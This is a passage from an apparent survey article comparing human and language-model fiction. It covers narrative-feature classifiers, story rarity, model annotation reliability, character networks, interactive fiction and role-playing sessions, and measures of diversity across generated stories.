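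Each model also had its own habits. Events escalated less in Claude's stories than in any others, and 88% of Gemini's stories had bleak and oppressive settings. The abstract lists dream sequences as GPT's habit, and 404 Media repeated this. In the latest version's detailed results, however, GPT's most distinctive feature is gossip and rumour, which mattered to the plot in 64% of its stories and 44% to 55% of the others, and dreams are no longer among its leading features. This change is a reason to trust the broad differences between people and models more than the descriptions of individual models.

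The broad contrasts do not seem limited to one genre. When Russell and colleagues sorted the test stories by topic, the score for telling human from machine ranged from 90.0% for mysteries to 96.2% for historical fiction. They found no significant differences among the six topics with at least 20 premises each. Those six included science fiction and mysteries but not historical fiction.

### Rarity

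Russell and colleagues also measured how unusual each story was. They put all the features on a common scale and calculated the distance between two stories as the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their features. A story's rarity is its average distance from the 25 stories nearest to it, so a story with an uncommon combination of features scores high.

On average, human stories were rarer than 71% of the reference collection, and machine stories were rarer than 49%. The human version was the rarest of the six for 57.8% of premises, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. But the rarest 1% of the test set contained almost as many machine stories (41) as human ones (42).

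This comparison favours the human stories because there are five machine stories for every human one. Even if both groups were equally varied, a machine story would tend to have more stories of its own kind nearby. Measuring each story's distance from the average of its own source avoids this problem. That distance was 33.2 for human stories and 27.4 for a typical model, so the human stories were more spread out. However, thousands of authors wrote the human stories, while each machine set came from a single model.

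On the same scale, the human average lay 6.6 units from a model's average, while two models' averages lay 4.3 units apart. Both distances are small compared with how far a story usually lies from its own group's average. The classifier does well because it combines many small differences.

### Length and edited prose

Three of the models wrote far less than the premises asked for. In the test set, the median human story had 4,973 words and the median machine story had 3,355. Russell and colleagues therefore selected 1,377 human and 1,377 machine stories of similar length and ran the classifier again. It still scored 93.2%, while a classifier that used only length scored 55.9%.

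This shows that length does not explain the accuracy, but it may still affect the individual contrasts. A 3,000-word story has less room for subplots and changes of place than a 5,000-word one, so length could account for part of the 22-percentage-point gap in stories without subplots. Recalculating the table for stories of equal length would show whether it does.

Another check tested whether editing the prose would make machine-written stories harder to detect. Gemini rewrote clichés, purple prose and similar faults in 278 of its own stories, and the classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. A small drop would be expected, since replacing a cliché doesn't change the events or the ending.

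Rewriting the whole story is a harder test of narrative features than light editing. *CraftAlign* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, trained to predict the 304 features. A second component looks for up to five changes that would bring a story closer to the human pattern, such as revealing a secret later. The system turns these changes into instructions, and another model rewrites the story. These rewrites moved closer to the human pattern than those produced by a general request to rewrite or by the same number of random instructions, and they also did better in a study with human readers. A planned revision can therefore change narrative features that survive light editing.

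Yang and colleagues also point out that the human average is not always the right target. A stated moral and a simple plot may suit a children's fable but spoil a psychological thriller. A machine-written fable with both would fit its genre better, even though it would be less like the average human story.

### Questions chosen to find differences

GPT-5.1 proposed the 304 features by looking for differences among the six versions, so features that people and models handled alike were unlikely to be included. The accuracy score therefore does not measure how different human and machine stories are overall.

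The training, validation and test sets together contain 10,172 premises, 100 fewer than the full collection, so Russell and colleagues seem to have kept the stories used for choosing the questions out of all three. The classifier was tested on new stories, and the differences carry over to them.

The boundary between style and narrative is also partly a matter of choice. The largest gap in the table is in emotion shown through the body, as when a writer describes a tightening chest instead of saying that someone was afraid. Russell and colleagues count this as a feature of character, but another researcher could reasonably call it style. Removing all the character features lowers the 93.2% score by only 1.2 points, so the score does not depend on that decision alone.

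### A model as the annotator

Gemini 3 Flash supplied all the answers, so the results depend on how accurate those answers are. When it labelled stories five times, its answers were very consistent, with an agreement score of 0.90 out of 1. This rules out much random error, but the model could still be making the same mistake every time.

For a check against people, two annotators each answered 240 questions about 12 stories. Russell and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

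κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Gemini scored 0.91 with one annotator and 0.77 with the other, an average of 0.84. The two annotators scored 0.74 with each other and gave the same answer 77% of the time, so Gemini agreed with each of them at least as closely as they agreed with each other. But the check used 240 answers for 304 features, less than one per feature. It therefore supports the labelling as a whole but provides almost no evidence about any single question, such as how explicit a theme is.

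Labelling errors that depend on a story's source could have created the contrasts between human and machine stories. Random errors could not have, because they would make the two groups look more alike. Russell and colleagues hid each story's source from Gemini, but Gemini still read the full prose, which is enough to identify the source almost perfectly. If Gemini detects themes more easily in the plain explanatory style of other models, or of its own stories, it could rate those themes as more explicit even when the plots are similar. People could test this by labelling a few hundred plot summaries rewritten in one neutral style.

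### What the premise leaves out and puts in

A 120-word premise has little room for a story's odd details or its references to other works, and some studies use even shorter premises. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), a model reduced prize-winning flash fiction to premises of under 20 words and left out the characters' names. One premise was about a parent's "heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss", and a conventional story is a natural response to a premise like that.

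The premises in *StoryScope* are more detailed, but they could also have widened the gap in named references. The model could add references and usually did not, so the result describes its default behaviour, but it does not show that the model would leave out a reference a writer had planned.

A premise can also supply the features that the study counts. In one sample premise, Temperance Brennan, a bioarchaeologist, examines burned human remains for the police, and the case ends up "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead". A model that ends the story with Brennan reflecting on life and death has followed the request. Machine stories resolved through inner understanding 47% of the time, and human stories 27%. Premises like this may account for some of that difference and for some of the stated themes.

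Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, used the same stories to examine how much the premise matters. The study covers 51,240 machine stories and 213 of the features. It compares the distance between two models' stories for the same premise with the distance between their stories for different premises on similar subjects:

Index = (distance for similar premises − distance for the same premise) ÷ distance for similar premises

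The result was 0.409, so stories from the same premise were about 41% closer. Leaving out the features most closely related to each premise lowered it only to 0.406, but this removed about two of the 213 features, too few to make much difference.

Sedaghat Payam calls this "residual convergence" and cautions that the term does not mean a tendency independent of the prompt. A habit shared by all the models in every story would reduce both distances, so the index cannot isolate it. The 41% mainly shows how much a specific premise determines about a story beyond its general subject. The analysis left out the human stories because the premises came from them. No other people wrote stories from those premises, so the analysis cannot show how much of the similarity between models would also appear between people given the same task.

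### People and models with the same premise

*Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023) reports an older experiment in which people and models had the same task of writing about love for an artificial human. O'Sullivan later analysed these stories with Delta. The 250 crowd workers wrote in June 2019, before ChatGPT was available, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 40 stories each in March 2023. The premises did not come from existing stories, so they could not have lost details from an original.

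The human stories had a wider range of themes. Loneliness was a theme in 25 and grief in 11, and others dealt with violence, obsession or society's disapproval. In one, a man uses an artificial woman to replace a partner who died in a fire. Beguš found none of these themes in the GPT stories. If GPT had written about loneliness as often as the workers did, in 10% of stories, the chance that none of its 80 stories would include it is about one in 5,000. For grief, the chance is about 3%.

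These counts depend on what qualifies as a theme. For example, one GPT story describes the creator as a loner who finds comfort in a workshop, and another reader might have counted loneliness as one of its themes.

GPT's stories usually began with "Once upon a time" and a brilliant inventor in a vague futuristic city, while one of the human stories opened with "Sam didn't know she wasn't human." Most of GPT's stories treated love between a human and a machine as a sign of social progress, and tended to end with a moral, such as that love knows no boundaries. People given the same premise wrote less uniformly, so the moralising in *StoryScope* probably doesn't come only from its detailed premises. However, this evidence comes from much older models and from a premise that invites a message about tolerance.

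On gender, the models' stories departed from tradition more often than the human ones. Women created the artificial human in 25% of GPT's stories and 10% of the workers'. Same-sex relationships appeared in 7.3% of the human stories and a quarter of GPT-4's, but in none of GPT-3.5's. Beguš suggests that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be more egalitarian. Not all the stories were independent, since some came from chats opened in the same window, and one GPT-4 story continued the love affair from the previous one.

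The figures for race are not comparable. GPT's stories contained no mention of race or ethnicity, and very few workers described a character's physical features. The human set looks more diverse because the workers later answered a questionnaire about their characters' race.

The questionnaire was more useful for tracing influences. Ten workers named the film *Her*, eight *Ex Machina* and six *Frankenstein*, and a few included the reference in their story. When Beguš tested the GPT models on passages with a character's name removed, they recognised all three works, so unfamiliarity with these works alone cannot explain any lack of named references in the models' stories.

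### Character networks in science fiction

*Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (Nonaka and Perry, 2025) uses only science fiction stories. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote about 250 each. The human set began with 255 Project Gutenberg stories of 3,000 to 15,000 words that Gemini 2.0 Flash had classified as science fiction.

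To build the networks, a program found the characters' names and merged different forms of the same name, such as "Mr. Holmes" and "Sherlock Holmes". It divided each story into about 100 passages and drew a tie between any two characters whose names appeared in the same passage. A second program classified the emotional tone of the passages as positive or negative. A tie counted as +1 if the passages the two characters shared were positive on average, and as −1 otherwise.

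Density is the share of possible ties between characters that occur. For *n* characters and *m* ties, it is 2*m* ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)). Ten characters can form 45 pairs, so a network with nine ties has a density of 0.2.

Nonaka and Perry dropped every network with fewer than ten characters or a density below 0.1. This left 168 of the 255 human stories but nearly all the machine ones. The last column of the table shows the average tie converted into the share of positive ties.

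| Source | Stories kept | Density | Average tie | Positive ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg | 168 | 0.182 | −0.061 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 251 | 0.372 | 0.659 | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 249 | 0.470 | 0.235 | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 | 0.378 | 0.312 | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 249 | 0.338 | 0.374 | 69% |

The models' characters met about twice as large a share of the other characters in their stories as human writers' characters did, and more of their relationships were positive. Nonaka and Perry conclude that models tend to write about close, friendly groups, without much drama.

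The prompt probably explains much of the density. It required ten chapters and 19 characters, the average number in the human stories. The model planned which characters would appear in which chapters and received the whole list again before writing each chapter, which made characters more likely to recur. A human author with 19 named characters may mention half of them only once.

How often a story names its characters also affects the result, because the program misses anyone who appears only as *he* or *she*. Nonaka and Perry noticed that the models repeated names more often, so a page-long argument between Mike and Anna could produce a tie in a machine story but none in a human one.

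The filter could have narrowed or widened the gap in density. It removed human stories with very loose networks, which would narrow the gap, but it also removed stories with small casts, where everyone tends to meet everyone else, which would widen it. Many classic short stories have only two or three characters, so the remaining 168 stories are an unusual selection.

Positive ties are less sensitive to these problems, but they measure the tone of a passage, not how two characters feel about each other. Two enemies who exchange compliments at a banquet could have a positive tie. The sample story by GPT-4o has chapters called "A Clash of Wills" and "The Battle for Control", so a high share of positive ties does not necessarily mean that a story lacks conflict.

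Nonaka and Perry give further support from clustering, which measures how often a character's contacts also meet one another. Among positive ties alone, clustering was 0.53 to 0.59 for the models and 0.26 for the human stories. This is largely the same finding measured again, because when most ties in a dense network are positive, removing the negative ones leaves most of the network intact and clustering stays high.

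### The age of the human science fiction

Much of the science fiction on Project Gutenberg comes from American magazines of the 1930s to the early 1960s whose copyright had lapsed. Nonaka and Perry do not discuss the age of these stories, though it could affect both results. The magazines published many stories of invasion, war and disaster, which would produce negative passages. Characters in these stories are often referred to by rank, such as "the captain", which a program that looks for names will miss. The program that judged tone may also be less reliable on older prose.

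Age cannot explain the differences between the models, which all received the same prompt. GPT-4o's average tie was 0.42 higher than GPT-4o mini's, while GPT-4o mini's was only 0.30 higher than the human average. Friendliness therefore depends greatly on the model, and the study does not support a single figure for all machine fiction.

Some evidence suggests that newer human writing is also darker than the models'. In the experiment by Beguš, crowd workers writing in 2019 included violence and social rejection in some of their stories, while GPT's stories were overwhelmingly positive about technology. The age of the human writing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference in tone. How much it explains is unknown, because nobody has run the network analysis on recent magazine science fiction.

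### Protagonists in recent amateur stories

*CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of age by taking 200 human stories from the previous year of a Reddit short-story forum, 50 in each of four genres: domestic fiction, romance, suspense, and science fiction with fantasy. Llama 70B inferred a premise from each story, and eight models wrote 4,400 stories from these premises. The models were GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama, Phi-3 and Mistral, most of them fairly small.

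The study classifies protagonists by eight pairs of opposites from the literary scholar Baruch Hochman's 1985 book *Character in Literature*. A character can be:

- stylised or natural
- coherent or incoherent
- whole or fragmentary
- literal or symbolic
- complex or simple
- transparent or opaque
- dynamic or static
- closed or open

A dynamic character changes during the story, and a closed character's storyline is fully resolved by the end. Brei and colleagues give Fred Weasley in the *Harry Potter* books as an example of a closed character, because his death completes his story, and contrast him with Draco Malfoy, whose future remains uncertain.

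Most human-written protagonists were open, while most machine-written ones were closed. The machine-written protagonists were more likely to change. In both groups, most protagonists were coherent, whole and transparent, perhaps because authors usually develop the protagonist most fully.

The labels are less reliable than those in *StoryScope*. Human annotators agreed only moderately on 100 test stories, with a kappa of 0.56. Llama 70B, which did the labelling and was also one of the eight writers, was scored against the annotators' final answers. Its macro-F1 was 84% for change, 75% for closure and 57% for wholeness, the last not far above guessing. The two main findings concern change and closure, the traits it labelled most accurately.

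Even for closure, it consistently labelled too few characters as closed, choosing that label for 25% of the test characters when the annotators had chosen it for 41%. The comparison is sound only if closed endings are missed about equally often in human and machine stories. Some amateurs may also post a piece they plan to continue, which would leave the protagonist's future open for practical reasons.

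The result for stylised characters is unclear. In one part of the paper, most protagonists written by people are stylised and most written by models are natural. In another, the models wrote more stylised characters than people did. These findings are hard to reconcile, so this trait is best left out of the comparison.

The finding on closure fits the tidier endings in *StoryScope*, although this study compared stories by recent amateurs, instead of anthologised professionals, with those of older and mostly smaller models. Professional polish and the age of the stories are therefore unlikely to explain the difference in endings. Model size also made little difference, since models above and below 14 billion parameters produced nearly the same mix of characters.

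Characters varied by genre. Among the machine stories, science fiction and fantasy had the highest shares of stylised and symbolic protagonists, and only 59% of the protagonists were closed. Domestic stories had hardly any stylised characters. Many of these patterns also appeared in the human stories, which suggests that the models adjusted their characters to the genre much as the amateurs did, while still resolving more of their storylines.

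## Interactive fiction and role-playing sessions

Unlike a short story, a work of interactive fiction has different text depending on the reader's choices, so researchers have to decide what to measure before they can compare human and machine works.

### Types of interactive fiction

In a parser-based game, the player types commands such as "open door", and a program called a parser interprets them using a limited vocabulary and grammar. In a choice-based game, the player picks from a list of options. In a hypertext game, as *From Masks to Worlds* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the player clicks on links embedded in the story. The types overlap. *Affordance Extraction with an External Knowledge Database for Text-Based Simulated Environments* (2022) notes that an author could turn a parser-based game into a choice-based one by listing every command the parser accepts.

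A gamebook is a printed, choice-based story in which the reader jumps between numbered sections. First Person Scholar's *To Grasp GAMEBOOKS, Turn to MEDIA ARCHAEOLOGY* traces the modern form to *The Cave of Time* (1979), the first book in the Choose Your Own Adventure series.

A role-playing session is a story that several people tell together, usually aloud, in a game such as Dungeons & Dragons. The game master describes the world and speaks for its minor characters, while each player speaks and acts for one hero.

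### What counts as the text

A researcher could treat a game's source code as the text, but code contains conditions and instructions that players never read. Collecting the text of every branch leaves these out but combines passages that no single player would see together. A transcript of one playthrough contains what a player read, but misses the other branches and includes the player's own words.

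*The Humming Revachol* (Liu, Arana-Catania and Orchard, 2026) studies the complete script of *Disco Elysium*, a human-written detective game from 2019. The script has about 70,000 lines of dialogue. Dice rolls and the player's earlier choices determine which lines appear, so one playthrough shows only a fraction of them.

When a language model writes its replies during play, as in the game AI Dungeon, the branches that nobody chooses are never written, so only transcripts are available to study. The same is true of tabletop role-playing sessions.

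Researchers can account for the player's words by separating the text by author. *The As-If Machine* (2026) did this for scenarios about public policy that people wrote with suggestions from a model. Classifiers using Biber features and other word counts distinguished human parts from machine parts over 90% of the time. The people supplied more of the emotion, and the model supplied more of the setting and physical detail. However, participants accepted only 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions, so the machine parts also reflect the participants' taste.

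In *Analysing Historical Distortion in Large Language Model Roleplay*, Glasauer, Jahrmann and Brandstetter (2026) had models act as game master in a museum-style installation in Vienna. Visitors used buttons to choose one of four actions each turn, so the models wrote all the words. In *Playing With AI* (2026), models instead played *Zork*, a text adventure from 1977, so the transcripts contain a human-written game and machine-written commands.

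### A story with two choices

An invented example is a story in six passages of 100 words each. The reader first decides how to reach a lighthouse and then whether to knock. Contractions are the measure of style, since they are more common in dialogue than in description.

| Passage | Contractions | Next passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The harbour at night | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 2. A talk with the ferryman | 9 | 4 |
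| 3. The cliff path, alone | 0 | 4 |
| 4. The lighthouse door | 1 | 5 or 6 |
| 5. The keeper answers | 8 | End |
| 6. An empty room | 0 | End |

The six passages have 20 contractions in 600 words, or 33 per 1,000. A reader who takes the ferry and knocks sees all 20 in 400 words, or 50 per 1,000. A reader who takes the cliff path and walks in without knocking sees three in 400 words, or 7.5 per 1,000. The average over the four possible routes is about 29 per 1,000, lower than for the whole script because every route includes passages 1 and 4, which have few contractions.

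If the source code adds 150 words of instructions, the rate for the whole work falls to 27. In a parser-based version, the player who met both the ferryman and the keeper might type 20 commands of two words each, which would lower that transcript's rate from 50 to 45. A researcher who compared complete human scripts with transcripts of machine games could therefore find a large difference in style even if the writing were identical.

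### Role-playing sessions without people

In *Collaborative Storytelling and LLM* (Maisto, 2025), four copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, played Dungeons & Dragons with one another, without human players. One copy was the game master and received a summary of a published adventure. The other three received descriptions of Grog, Pike and Vax, characters from *Critical Role*, a web series in which a group of people play the game for an audience.

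Each session began with the prompt "Please start the adventure!" The game master replied, then Grog, Pike and Vax in turn, each seeing what the others had just said. Their replies went back to the game master, and the loop continued until it reached 200 turns per player or a usage limit. The game master's replies could be up to 200 tokens long, Grog's and Pike's up to 100, and Vax's up to 50. The eight sessions averaged about 10,700 tokens.

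Maisto compared them with four kinds of human text, eight of each: everyday conversations, academic discussions, *Critical Role* transcripts and fantasy novels such as *The Hobbit*. The measures came mainly from linguists' lists of spoken and written features, which partly overlap with Biber's contrast between involved and informational language. The measures included variety of vocabulary, rare and academic words, repetition, sentence length, subordinate clauses, verb tense and connectives such as *because*.

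The machine sessions did not match any of the human groups. Like the novels, they had many noun modifiers and a fairly varied vocabulary, but 72% of their verbs were in the present tense, compared with 35% in the novels and just over half in the recorded speech. They also had the longest sentences of any group. About 4% of their words came from a standard academic list, compared with 3% in both the novels and the human sessions.

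The most informative comparison separates the game master from the players. Sentence length is on the paper's own scale, so only the ratios matter.

| Measure | Human game master | Human players | Machine game master | Machine players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 2.35 | 1.46 | 3.69 | 3.31 |
| Subordinate clauses per sentence | 1.65 | 0.63 | 3.72 | 3.01 |
| Vocabulary diversity | 13.2 | 6.5 | 22.0 | 17.6 |
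| First-person pronoun ratio | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The human game master's sentences were about 60% longer than the human players', while the machine game master's were only 11% longer than the machine players'. People used something close to written narration for the game master and casual speech for the players, but the model wrote in much the same style for both. The model did give the characters different voices, such as Grog's broken grammar ("Grog love treasure!"), which was in keeping with his description. But its players also narrated their own gestures and expressions, which the human players seldom did.

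Two of Maisto's other results seem to come from how the scores are calculated. The concreteness score is the sum of the words' concreteness ratings divided by 100 times the number of tokens. Since no word is rated above 700, no text should score above 7, yet conversation averages 12.82. Scores also decrease as average text length increases across all five groups, from the short conversations to the novels at 0.37. The machine sessions' higher score than the human sessions (3.14 against 0.95) is therefore poor evidence that the model used more concrete words, or that it planned less, as Maisto suggests.

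The cohesion score has a different fault, in that it mostly measures how much the rates of connectives vary. Maisto first adds up the rates of four kinds of connective, giving causal ones the most weight, and gets 22.0 for the human sessions and 16.3 for the machine sessions. The final score is the logarithm of the standard deviation within each group, with that weighted sum as the base. On this score, the human sessions are fifteen times as cohesive as the machine sessions (0.105 against 0.007), although by the weighted sums the model used only about a quarter fewer connectives.

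The human sessions are also hard to compare with the machine sessions. All eight come from one series, so they show how one group plays but not how much groups differ. Most come from the middle of long campaigns, where people have past events to discuss, while each machine session started a new adventure, which could explain some of the difference in tense. The people were also speaking, while the models were writing. Many people play the same kind of game by typing on forums and chat servers, and a comparison with their logs would show whether the long sentences come from the model or simply from writing.

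Maisto also looked at plot, but only in the machine sessions. The events and endings varied a good deal, though an innkeeper or blacksmith named Grimbold appeared in four of the eight sessions to warn of danger. Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026), in *CriticaLLM*, had four models write 200 role-playing plots each to measure repetition on a larger scale. For every model, the average similarity between embeddings of its plots was above 0.7, out of a maximum of 1. All the plots had the same theme and main characters, which would make human plots similar too, but the researchers collected no human plots for comparison.

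### A rewritten game and generated worlds

In *Once Upon a Time There Was a LLM*, Doukeris, Preuss and Barbero (2025) used *Beneath Floes*, a choice-based game written by a person. They gave GPT-4o each paragraph of 80 to 100 words with the instruction "rewrite this" and put the results into a copy of the game. This changed only the wording and kept the human author's plot and branches.

Ten people played both versions, and six correctly identified the machine's. Some mentioned grammar, vocabulary or an academic tone as clues. The researchers then showed 43 people five versions of one paragraph. About 66% thought the original was human, compared with 45% for the plain rewrite and 63% for a version that GPT-4o had made as simple as possible. This suggests that readers associate complicated wording with machines, but a test of one paragraph is weak evidence.

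Doukeris and colleagues also asked which version people preferred, but neither preferences nor guesses show how the wording differed. The two games are well suited to measuring this, since each human paragraph has a machine counterpart with the same content and the same place in the plot. Counting Biber features in both versions would take little work, but it would show only how GPT-4o rewrites existing text, much like the study of detective novels by Suvanto and colleagues.

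An older experiment generated the game world as well as its descriptions. *Bringing Stories Alive* (Ammanabrolu, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) used a question-answering model to find the places, characters and objects in plot summaries of mysteries and fairy tales. The system connected the places into a map using answers to questions such as which places a visitor could reach from each location. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, then wrote the descriptions after further training on plot summaries in the same genre. Some were incoherent, such as the description of the Sherlock Holmes villain John Clay as "Short, stocky, and one of the taller kind".

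For one mystery and one fairy tale, a person also built a game from the same story, within the same size limits. Players explored the machine's game and one alternative, then said which fitted its genre better. Among those who played the human game, 75% chose it for the mystery and 69% for the fairy tale. These judgements of genre adherence favour the human author, but only about a dozen people made each comparison. If 13 players chose at random, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 would occur about a quarter of the time. The researchers report how many places and characters the generated maps contained, but not how many the human games contained.

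### Measuring the branches

A gamebook can be drawn as a network with a point for each passage and an arrow for each choice. This network shows how the plot can unfold, which a character network does not. The lighthouse story has six points, six arrows, two endings and four routes. Passages 1 and 4 are branching points, and passage 4 is also a merging point, where two routes meet.

Merging branches keeps the number of passages manageable. If the ferry and the cliff path led to separate lighthouse scenes with separate endings, the author would need nine passages instead of six, and a reader would see four-ninths of the text instead of two-thirds. With ten successive two-way choices and no merging, the story would need 1,024 endings.

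These counts treat all routes alike, although readers may favour some of them. Guex, in *Refining the Computational Analysis of Interactive Fiction*, uses a method called bag-of-paths, which assigns a probability to every route. In its standard form, a route's weight is

weight = chance of the route under random choices × *e*^(−cost ÷ *T*)

The weights are then rescaled to sum to one. A route's penalty might be its length or danger, and *T* is the imagined reader's temperature, not a language model's. The reader chooses almost at random when *T* is high and nearly always takes the route with the lowest penalty when *T* is low. If the cliff path has a penalty one unit higher than the ferry's and *T* is 1, 73% of readers take the ferry. The expected rate of contractions in the lighthouse story then rises from 29 to 34 per 1,000 words.

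The method also gives the probability of reaching any passage and shows which passages tend to occur on the same route. Guex applied it to Joe Dever's first *Lone Wolf* gamebooks and used language models only for analysis, to rate how dangerous each choice was and assess whether the resulting stories made sense.

Other researchers have mapped human works. The Marginalian's *Nonsequential Narratives* (2009) describes Christian Swinehart's diagrams of 12 Choose Your Own Adventure books, which show the number of choices on each page and how happy each ending is. *Branching Narratives* (2024) used the networks of games of this kind to build a test of whether a program can recognise decisions that change the plot. Hypertext is harder to map because a link may be part of the story or just part of a navigation menu. *Reading "The Unknown" with a Network Mapping Device* cautions that drawing a hypertext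 novel's network already involves interpreting the novel.

The fullest counts for machine-written works come from Taveekitworachai, Nimpattanavong and colleagues (2024), in *Multiverse of Greatness*. They had Claude 3 Opus write 20 visual novels, which are choice-based games with pictures, and stored each as a network. The games averaged about 650 passages, though playing one took only about 15 minutes. The average was 721 passages when Claude was given the earlier events of the branch it was continuing, and 578 when it was given only the initial outline. The second average was lower partly because Claude more often wrote fewer choices than the prompt required, sometimes leaving the player with only one option.

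However, most of the structure came from the researchers, who set the number of chapters and endings and the range of choices. *GENEVA* (2023) also specified the number of beginnings, endings and storylines in its prompts. *Node-Based Editing for Multimodal Generation of Text, Audio, Image, and Video* (2025) tested only whether a system produced a branching plot when asked, which it did in all ten trials. According to *SENSE* (2026), language models still leave out links, drop branches and invent connections in such stories.

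None of these projects compared its machine-written networks with human ones, so they cannot show whether models branch less, merge more or write happier endings than human authors. Direct comparisons of style are also scarce. Maisto's covers spoken role-playing, and the two text-game experiments relied on players' judgements. Human writing available for comparison includes the mapped gamebooks and the dialogue from role-playing video games that Rüdein (2025) analysed with Biber's method in *Exploring Dialogue in RPG Video Games*. A researcher could give a model the premise and length of a *Lone Wolf* book, let it decide where to branch, and then compare its network and prose with the book's.

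## Variety among texts of one genre

A model may write a fine ghost story on request and then write much the same one for the next hundred people who ask.

### Four levels of variety

Researchers usually measure variety within a single text by how often the writer repeats words. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) found that texts by four GPT models had a more varied vocabulary than human texts, which agrees with what Suvanto and colleagues found in GPT-4.1's detective rewrites.

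Researchers can measure variety by comparing a model's answers to one prompt, which shows whether the model writes a hundred different stories when given the same premise a hundred times. Comparing answers across prompts shows whether the same names and endings turn up in a romance and a ghost story. Comparing models shows whether a reader who switches assistants gets anything new.

A finding about the variety of one model's texts may not hold for the texts of several models combined. If five models each wrote only one plot, and each wrote a different plot, no model would show any variety of plot, but together they would produce five plots. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports variety within each model separately from the variety of all the models' answers combined.

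### Average distance and repeated plots

The most common measure for a set of texts is the average pairwise distance. For *n* texts, it is

*D* = sum of *d*(*i*, *j*) over all pairs ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2)

The distance *d* is usually 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Cosine similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common.

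Suppose a model writes ten ghost stories and a group of people writes another ten. In eight of the model's stories, a widow hears the piano at night, finds the lid open and realises that her husband has come to say goodbye. The house, the names and the tune change each time. An editor who saw only one of these eight might well accept it. The model's other two stories each have a different plot. The human stories have five plots, with two stories for each.

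Suppose two stories with the same plot are 0.1 apart and any other two are 0.5 apart. Each set has 45 pairs of stories. In the machine set, 28 pairs share a plot, so the mean distance *D* is (28 × 0.1 + 17 × 0.5) ÷ 45, or 0.25. In the human set, only five pairs share a plot, so *D* is 0.46.

However, the average does not show how the stories are distributed. Ten stories with ten different plots, each 0.25 from all the others, would have the same *D* as the machine set. Researchers who can label the plots can avoid this problem by using *p*, the share of stories with each plot. The Shannon index is −Σ *p* ln *p*, and raising *e* to that power gives the effective number of plots. The Simpson index, 1 − Σ *p*², is the chance that two random draws have different plots.

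| Set of ten stories | Average distance | Effective number of plots | Simpson index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine (one plot eight times, two others once) | 0.25 | 1.9 | 0.34 |
| Human (five plots, twice each) | 0.46 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| Ten mildly different plots | 0.25 | 10.0 | 0.90 |

### One author or a hundred

Each model is in effect a single author, which could explain the tight clusters O'Sullivan found. But a model asked for a hundred stories usually writes each one in a new conversation, with no record of the other 99. A human author can remember using a detail and avoid repeating it. In this respect, the machine stories are more like stories by a hundred people who have never read one another's work.

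The variety among a model's texts can be compared with the variety among texts by one author or by a hundred authors, but neither comparison is quite fair. One author remembers their earlier texts, which would explain part of any difference from the model. With a hundred authors, part of the difference would come from ordinary differences between people. A hundred authors are still the right comparison for measuring what readers would lose if one model replaced them all.

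Forum stories add a complication, because people who reply to the same premise can read earlier replies and avoid repeating them. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* reduced this effect by using only pairs of human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other.

### Sixty models and sixty people

Another solution is to compare many models with many people. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked 60 models and 60 people in the UK for stories of up to five sentences. Each story had to include three cue words, such as *stamp*, *letter* and *send*, and avoid the obvious storyline. Each model and person wrote one story for each of four sets of cue words. The researchers removed one participant and stories of unsuitable length, which left 431.

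Researchers calculated each story's average distance to all the others written from the same cue words. The human stories were further apart than the machine stories for every set of cue words. People also wrote more varied stories when the cue words were unrelated, as with *organ*, *empire* and *comply*, while the models did not. The phrase "in the heart of the" occurred 33 times in the machine stories, whereas no five-word phrase occurred more than twice in the human ones.

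The 60 models are less independent than the 60 people, since they come from about two dozen developers and many are different sizes of the same model. This could account for some of the gap.

Judges disagreed sharply about which stories were more creative, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Judges | Human stories | Machine stories | Correct about who or what wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
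| 96 lay raters | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| Three language models | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

The experts, graduate psychology students with creative writing experience, gave higher ratings to stories that were more distant from the others. The lay raters and the models gave those stories lower ratings, and gave higher ratings to stories with more distinct words. Ismayilzada and colleagues conclude that complicated language can look creative to an untrained reader.

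Their statistical model does not include who wrote each story. Human stories were shorter and differed more from one another, so any judge who preferred human writing for some other reason would seem to favor difference. The amount of reading may matter too. The experts rated all 431 stories and may have tired of repeated elements such as magical stamps and bustling city settings, while the lay raters saw an average of about 14 stories each.

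### Plot elements that recur

*Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that a machine story may seem new until a reader has seen several more. The researchers gave GPT-4 most of a very short story by Franz Kafka in which a lost man asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells him to give up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations was similar. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 of the continuations mentioned a bakery.

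To measure this, the researchers cut a story into segments of 30 or 50 words. They stopped the story at each earlier point *j*, had a model write 20 continuations from there, and asked GPT-4 whether each one contained the plot element in question. If *p*(*j*) is the share that did, the element's score is

score = sum of 0.9^*j* × (−ln *p*(*j*)) ÷ sum of 0.9^*j*

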